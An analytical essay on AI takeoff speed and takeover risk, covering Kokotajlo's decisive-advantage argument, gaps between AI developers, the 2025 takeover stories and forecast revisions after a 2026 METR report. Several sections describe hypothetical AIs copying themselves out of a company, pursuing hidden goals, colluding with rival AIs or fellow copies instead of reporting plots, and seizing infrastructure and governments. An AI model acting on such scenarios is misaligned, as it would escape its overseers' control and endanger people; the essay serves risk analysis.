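People who expect many AIs often argue that no single project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that a project could become able to take over the world without doing so. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and still saw a chance of 30 per cent or more that one project, or one AI, would gain that ability.

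His evidence came from military history. He believed that at several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should give as large an advantage as thirty years did then. The comparison overstates the leader's advantage, since the Germany of 1939 would have struggled in 1910 without the trade and supplies it depended on.

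Kokotajlo then explained how a project might build such a lead. Every project can use published discoveries, but the leader can also use its own secrets, so it can have more ideas to use than any single rival, even if its rivals together discover far more. He expected secrets to leak only a little faster than they do now, because the people and institutions keeping them would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb. AI companies also wouldn't have to sell their best ideas to survive, since investors were already supporting some of them through years of losses.

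He later withdrew a central part of this argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If it supplies 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

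Kokotajlo still thought a company could win if it did about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead of the others, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that the company could gain control of its government through lobbying and activism, without having to fight it, and that by then the company's own AIs might already control the company.

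### How far apart developers are

The leading companies are weeks apart by public measures. On Epoch AI's capability index in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, as Mantell and Stewart report. Epoch AI had found that 8 points corresponded to about four months in early 2026, so the 3-point gap is roughly six weeks. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record to 174 in November, a 5-point gain that exceeded the October gap between the three companies.

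Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. For each one, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a closed model first reached its score to 3 December. The best, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and the count rose by one each day after that.

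The gap depends on the ability measured. In cybersecurity, which would matter in most takeover attempts, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier measured four to seven months for slightly older models, and its page *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put it at eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

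A model half a year behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open model from Barry's comparison built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An AI trying to dominate the world would have to neutralize such weaker rivals as well as outscore them.

These figures cover only publicly available models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That weakens the figures as evidence against Kokotajlo, since his argument is about a leader that keeps its best work secret.

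### What three months would be worth

Kimi's 93-day lag is about three months. The effect of a three-month lead during an intelligence explosion depends on who speeds up and when. The table assumes progress becomes ten times as fast as today.

| Who speeds up tenfold | Lead, in months of progress at today's pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 months |
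| Both companies, on the same day | 3 | 9 days |
| Each company, once its own AI reaches a certain level | 30, after both have sped up | 3 months |
| Only the leader, a year later | 111 | 111 months |

The second row could describe a speed-up from published methods or cheaper chips, which help everyone at once. The third is more likely if a company's own AI does the research and the company doesn't share that AI. The leader reaches the level needed for the speed-up first and makes 30 months of progress in the three months before the follower gets there. The two then advance at the same speed, like Kokotajlo's cars. In the last row, the leader makes 120 months of progress in a year while the follower makes 12, which puts the follower nine months past the leader's starting point.

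Thirty months is about the time from GPT-4's release to September 2025. A company with a lead that long would win most customers, but it probably couldn't have used the AI of 2025 to defeat a government. The same lead could matter far more if it separated AIs that can design weapons or run armies from AIs that can't, so the length of a lead isn't enough to determine whether it is decisive.

There has been no recent sign of one company pulling away from the rest. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled since October 2025, yet a year later OpenAI was level with it on Epoch AI's index, and Google was closer to the front than it had been since February. Whatever sped up Anthropic may have helped its rivals too, or Anthropic may have started from further back. A twofold speed-up with people still doing much of the work is also limited evidence about what would happen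 in a tenfold one.

### The takeover stories of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a new version of the single-AI story that relies little on rapid self-improvement. In it, a company has an AI called Sable that thinks better the more chips it uses. The company runs it on a huge number of chips, so Sable starts out well ahead of earlier models. It copies itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and later causes a disease that leaves people dependent on its help. At first it doesn't create a smarter successor, because the successor might not share its goals. It becomes vastly superhuman only after people have lost most of their power to stop it.

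So the story would still work if the loop of AI improving AI turned out to be weak. It depends much more on the jump at the beginning, and on no rival AI exposing or defeating Sable while its plan unfolds. With several companies only weeks apart, it is hard to assume that no rival would do so. The usual defence is that such a story is only an illustration, but that gives no reason to expect Sable's rivals to be less inventive than Sable.

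*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading company more competition and makes self-improvement central. The company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and automates its research with hundreds of thousands of copies of one model. The copies act together, pursue goals that differ from the company's, and design a successor to serve those goals. In one of the two endings, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, the American AI and its Chinese counterpart bargain and agree to replace themselves with an AI they design together. Their governments welcome this as a peace agreement, and the new AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

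That plot starts with several AIs and ends with one. A binding agreement between AIs could be enough to create Bostrom's singleton. In Critch's fastest story, three automated organizations also divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a fight. So having several powerful AIs doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer any of them.

Such a bargain would be difficult because each AI would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises, and either might gain more by warning people about the other. Governments could encourage such warnings while they still controlled the chips and power stations that both AIs needed.

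### When copies count as one agent

Cooperation would be easier among copies of the same model. A company might run a million copies at once, each with the same weights but its own instructions and record of what it has done. Whether they amount to one agent depends on their goals and behavior. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, and each pursues only its own client's interests, they are rivals. They have nothing to bargain over if both aim for the same outcome for the world.

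Critch suggests an informal test, though he advises against relying on it. A process that runs across many agents counts as an agent itself if it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. A team of copies could easily pass, because the others can take over from any copy that its operators shut down. But an ordinary company also passes, even though people inside companies sometimes report wrongdoing. The single-AI story needs the stricter condition that no member will act against the group.

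Suppose 10,000 copies take part in a plot, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 22,000. If they all make the same decision, because they reason identically from the same information, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since their instructions and experiences differ. Even so, more copies of one model may add very little protection.

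Copies can also fail together without coordinating. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, warns that when near-identical agents share a weakness, their failure can look like agreement. If a company asks five copies to check a sixth, all five may confidently approve the same mistake. Checking with a different developer's model should help, unless training gave both models the same fault.

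AI agents cooperated in some real incidents in 2026. Agents can cooperate on a single task without sharing a purpose beyond it, so these incidents don't show that all copies of a model share one lasting goal.

In 2002 Yudkowsky expected that an AI project might never see a reason to divide its computers among several minds. Companies now divide theirs among enormous numbers of copies of a model, so his expectation looks clearly mistaken. The mistake would matter much less if those copies turned out to have the same goals and make the same decisions. A world with four leading developers might then contain only about four independent agents, however many copies were running.

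## Was it evidence or salience?

Nobody yet knows how strong the loop of AI improving AI is, or how many independent agents a world full of AI copies would contain. So we can't judge the shift in opinion by whether people reached the right answer, and it is easier to examine how they changed their minds. People who follow evidence should change their views after it arrives, only on the matters it bears on, and by about as much as it warrants. They should also change back if later evidence supports their earlier view. People who follow salience would change their views whenever something vivid happens, and would tend to adopt or drop a whole story at once.

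### Timing

The timing suggests that the specialists were not just reacting to salience. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had already lowered their estimates for the single-AI story, two years before ChatGPT. AlphaGo Zero, the most vivid result of the preceding years, had favoured that story.

Readers of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky in late 2021 moved the other way, also without a chatbot to prompt them. Forecasters on the site Metaculus were predicting whether takeoff would be slow by Christiano's doubling test. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts their forecast at 69 per cent, down about 4 per cent after the debate. Rafael Harth asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky), and the median went from 5 to 7. People who finish such a long debate are unusual, but they had apparently responded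 to arguments in a chat log, which is far from vivid evidence.

Timing is less helpful for the years after 2022. The survey of specialists took place in 2020, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was followed by a second, larger drop, the one Byrnes complains about.

### Specificity

The record of language models is strong evidence against a machine becoming superintelligent overnight in a basement, and some evidence against a single winner. It is a poor guide to what happens once AIs do AI research. A careful reader would therefore have abandoned the basement story, become less sure of a single winner, and kept about the same view of the feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs.

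AI researchers in general behaved much like that careful reader. After the first year of chatbots, they expected human-level AI much sooner but hardly changed their opinion of the intelligence-explosion argument. However, few of them had ever believed the classic story, so few could have abandoned it.

The specialists' record is mixed. Greenblatt kept the parts of the story separate and thought a sudden leap by a small team much less likely than some kind of jump. The reader who told Byrnes they had forgotten about AIs other than language models had stopped thinking about the whole subject. If Byrnes describes his amused colleagues fairly, so had they.

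### Proportion

An invented example shows how far smooth early progress should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose such progress has a probability of 0.9 if the gradual view is right and 0.6 if the fast view is right. Someone who starts with even odds should multiply them by the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, which lowers the probability of the fast view from 50 per cent to 40. If that person now hardly ever mentions the fast view, smooth progress can't be the whole reason.

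More years of smooth progress would add little evidence against a fast takeoff. Most people who expect one think progress will look ordinary until AI can do the research, so after three smooth years both sides expect a fourth. If each smooth year were fresh evidence of the same strength, it would take between five and six to lower the probability of a fast takeoff to 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6, which depends on what the person meant by a fast takeoff. The table keeps the gradual view's 0.9 and starts each version of the fast-takeoff view at 50 per cent.

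| Version of the fast view | Probability it gives to smooth early progress | Probability of this version afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Progress looks ordinary until AIs do the research | 0.9 | 50% |
| A jump could come at any stage | 0.6 | 40% |
| An obscure project leaps to superintelligence before useful AI spreads | 0.1 | 10% |

In 2021, Yudkowsky described his forecast in terms close to the first row. Many readers of the older texts had probably pictured something like the last row. They were right to drop that almost entirely, and their only mistake would have been to drop the first row too.

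Other evidence can justify a larger fall. Greenblatt thought the wave of investment in AI favoured the gradual view by two to one. If that is separate from the evidence of smooth progress, the figure in the middle row falls from 40 per cent to 25. Someone whom Christiano's essay persuaded in 2018 had a further reason to doubt the fast view, unrelated to chatbots. Together, these reasons could make the fast view a minority opinion, but they would hardly justify treating it as a joke.

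### Attention and probability

Researchers can be right to reduce their attention to a scenario by more than they reduce its probability. Suppose a researcher thinks a gradual takeoff is 60 per cent likely and a fast one 40 per cent. A year of work would remove 1 per cent of the danger in a gradual takeoff, because there are systems to experiment on, but only 0.2 per cent in a fast one. The expected benefit is 0.6 per cent for work on the gradual scenario (60 per cent of 1) and 0.08 per cent for work on the fast one (40 per cent of 0.2). The researcher should spend the whole year on the gradual scenario, and so should others in the same position, until the easy work runs out. Counting their papers would then give the false impression that none of them believed in a fast takeoff.

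The fast scenario may also deserve more attention than its probability suggests, because people would have to finish all their preparation before a sudden takeoff began. In a gradual one, they could do much of the work later, with warnings and weaker AIs to learn from. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right beforehand and more about helping governments and companies steer it.

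A commenter quoted there, Raemon, distrusted the appeal of the gradual scenario. Simple machine-learning systems running out of control, Raemon wrote, "feels like the sort of problem that is easier to reason about", whether or not it is easier to solve. Someone who solved it would still have no plan for an AI that improves itself. Raemon didn't find the gradual world comforting either, since a plan made early could fail once half-powerful AIs had changed the situation. So researchers' sense of where they can be useful may depend partly on what they find comfortable to think about. Forecasts are better evidence of neglect than research agendas, because convenience is no reason to give a scenario a lower probability.

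### The reversal of November 2026

If the fast view declined because of evidence, contrary evidence should revive it, including among people who had moved away from it. METR provided such evidence in its assessment of 5 November 2026, estimating that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a good test case because it publishes its forecasts every few months and explains the changes.

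The group had already revised its forecasts in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) then found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario.

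By April, newer models had improved at programming faster than the group expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave his median as November 2027. These were modest adjustments in response to fairly dull data, made long before anyone had read METR's assessment.

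The next revision was much bigger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR within five days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculating that METR's estimates implied AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 per cent.

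All of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AIs could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. They named METR's report as the biggest single influence.

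The change is in the direction one would hope for, but its size is harder to judge. When a result looks very improbable, a forecaster has reason to doubt both the forecast and the result. Suppose someone gives the speed-up a 4 per cent chance, and METR is four times as likely to report it if it is real as if it isn't. The report then raises the chance to only 14 per cent. METR would have to be more than 24 times as likely to report the speed-up if it is real for the report to make it more likely than not.

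The AI Futures researchers mainly concluded that their model had been wrong, though a first look at the reasons was inconclusive. That is defensible, since the 4 per cent figure is only as reliable as the model that produced it. But one of their new methods kept only the old model's runs that matched METR's estimate, and so assumed the estimate was correct. That method gave a median of February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They said they had published in a hurry and that the modelling might contain errors.

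Tom Davidson had written about the software loop with Eth. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he changed his mind a lot about how soon AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately about whether an explosion will follow. He divided the loop into three links and asked what METR had shown about each.

- **From more capable AI to more research labour.** This link looked much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress seemed to have produced a great deal of extra labour.
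- **From more labour to more effective research.** Here he moved only slightly. Progress had doubled without faster growth in training computers, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the milder view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- **From more research to more capable AI.** He thought this link a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress seemed to have come more easily than expected.

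Davidson adds that the speed-up is a problem for sceptics even if AI didn't cause it. If progress is faster and AI's labour isn't the reason, then each unit of research is yielding more, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up a lot. He thought an explosion "could still go either way" and was less confident of one than the AI Futures authors. He is the clearest example in this episode of someone who changed his views only on the questions the evidence addressed.

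### Old news

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought they came too late. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he told readers in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He thought the companies had been open about their internal pace, and he asked what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to contain.

The record largely supports him. AI Futures' August forecast cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. Brinsa (2026) recalls in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly acknowledged a substantial but less than twofold speed-up that same month. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for a new model gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before his first post on METR's findings. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15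 to 1.3 times for the year.

If most of the information was already public, something else must have moved people in November. METR offered a single memorable number, a graph with a bend in it, and the drama of outsiders going into a secretive company. The shift therefore looks like an effect of salience, which this time favoured the fast view.

AI Futures had a reason for holding back, though. It had read the staff surveys in August and discounted them because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A company might well report a speed-up whether or not it had a large one, so its claim is weak evidence. The same claim is stronger evidence when it comes from METR. Anthropic had also told outsiders a little less than it knew. According to Brinsa, the private version of its August report put the central estimate just below two, with the true figure possibly higher. METR's *Review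 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Outsiders may still have discounted the companies' predictions too heavily. Twelve days before METR published, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Todd found that professional-grade forecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

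After METR published its report, readers could treat one another's reactions as evidence. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Christiano gave lectures and a long interview. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his forecasts when he heard that interview. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) says it added "further fuel to this process". It is reasonable to learn from people who know more, but much of what they knew came from the same report.

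Suppose METR's findings should double the odds of an early explosion, from even to two to one (67 per cent). A reader who also counts three reactions to those findings as separate evidence of equal strength will reach sixteen to one (94 per cent). This is how the informational part of an availability cascade works, and the redactions make the error worse because outsiders cannot check the original evidence.

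Mowshowitz also worried about overreaction. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and thought some people had begun to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. The return to the fast view was therefore better justified in its direction than in its timing. The evidence favoured the move, but many people waited for a striking report before making it.

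### Christiano's two forecasts of one in three

Paul Christiano had done as much as anyone to argue people out of the fast-takeoff story. In 2022 he reportedly gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about one chance in three to superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk that AIs take over during that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Wells (2026), *Driverless*, reports that Christiano had opened a lecture series in Toronto a week earlier by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years.

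The matching fractions are a coincidence. In 2022 he was estimating how a takeoff would go, whenever it came, and in 2026 he was estimating a date. His view on dates has changed a great deal since 2022, when he gave AI only a 25 per cent chance of transforming the world by 2040.

Christiano has changed his view of the mechanism much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016. Christiano's main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development, which rapidly increases the quality and quantity of labour going into it, a loop he had already accepted in 2018.

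The shift shows in his own doubling test, which looks for a four-year doubling of world output. That requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and output was growing by just under 3 per cent when he and Yudkowsky debated. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, there will almost certainly have been no such doubling before it.

Takeoff could still count as slow, because factories and power stations take time to build. If output grew by 3 per cent in the year superintelligence arrived and by 20, 30 and 40 per cent in the next three, it would more than double in four years without doubling in any one of them. But by then an AI able to overthrow a government would have existed for three years. As Kokotajlo had argued in 2020, the early warning that made a slow takeoff seem safer would have come too late.

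So Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that overwhelming AI arrives within a year, in an economy that AI has barely changed. In 2018 he had expected the economy to change first. His total probability for overwhelming AI coming first is higher than a third on almost any assumption, because it could also come first if superintelligence takes longer. He hasn't published a total, but as an illustration, if he still gave that order one chance in three in those cases, it would be about 56 per cent (a third, plus a third of two-thirds).

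This looks like a change of mind in response to evidence, partly because he had predicted a similar change. Before he lost the mathematics wager, he said that losing it might make him think a hard takeoff much more likely.

Christiano has also moved closer to the old story in which a single AI takes over. In his 2019 essay, many AIs spread through the economy and fail together. In the scenario he described to Patel, as Häggström retells it, a swarm of agents inside one AI company gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. Whether they count as one agent depends on how closely they share goals. Christiano had conceded in 2019 that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the single-AI story, so a shorter forecast would move him that way even if his other views hadn't changed.

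### What the same evidence leaves open

Three weeks after METR's report, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil still disagreed widely. In their discussion with Patel, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Even using Erdil's higher figure, their odds differed by a factor of at least four. It would take three or four independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as smooth progress in the invented example, to move one of them to the other's estimate.

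Erdil traced most of the gap to whether better AI could drive rapid progress with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data. If it could, each generation of AI would use the same resources far more efficiently than the last, and ten years of progress might perhaps take six months. He didn't think the evidence was good enough to give that a high probability. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected present weaknesses, such as AIs needing so much data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

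Each may also be giving most weight to the evidence closest to his own work. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, which had reported no significant speed-up in October, while Kokotajlo's group had just rebuilt its forecast around Anthropic. Neither man said this was the reason.

They also disagreed about how much the good behaviour of current AIs reveals about future ones that outnumber and outthink people. Byrnes had warned against inferring how those future AIs will behave from how current ones do, and METR's figures have no bearing on the question. Both sides of the disagreement still thought that civilization needed a serious plan, and that the difference between their probabilities was too small to change that.

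Their expectations for 2027 are easier to tell apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
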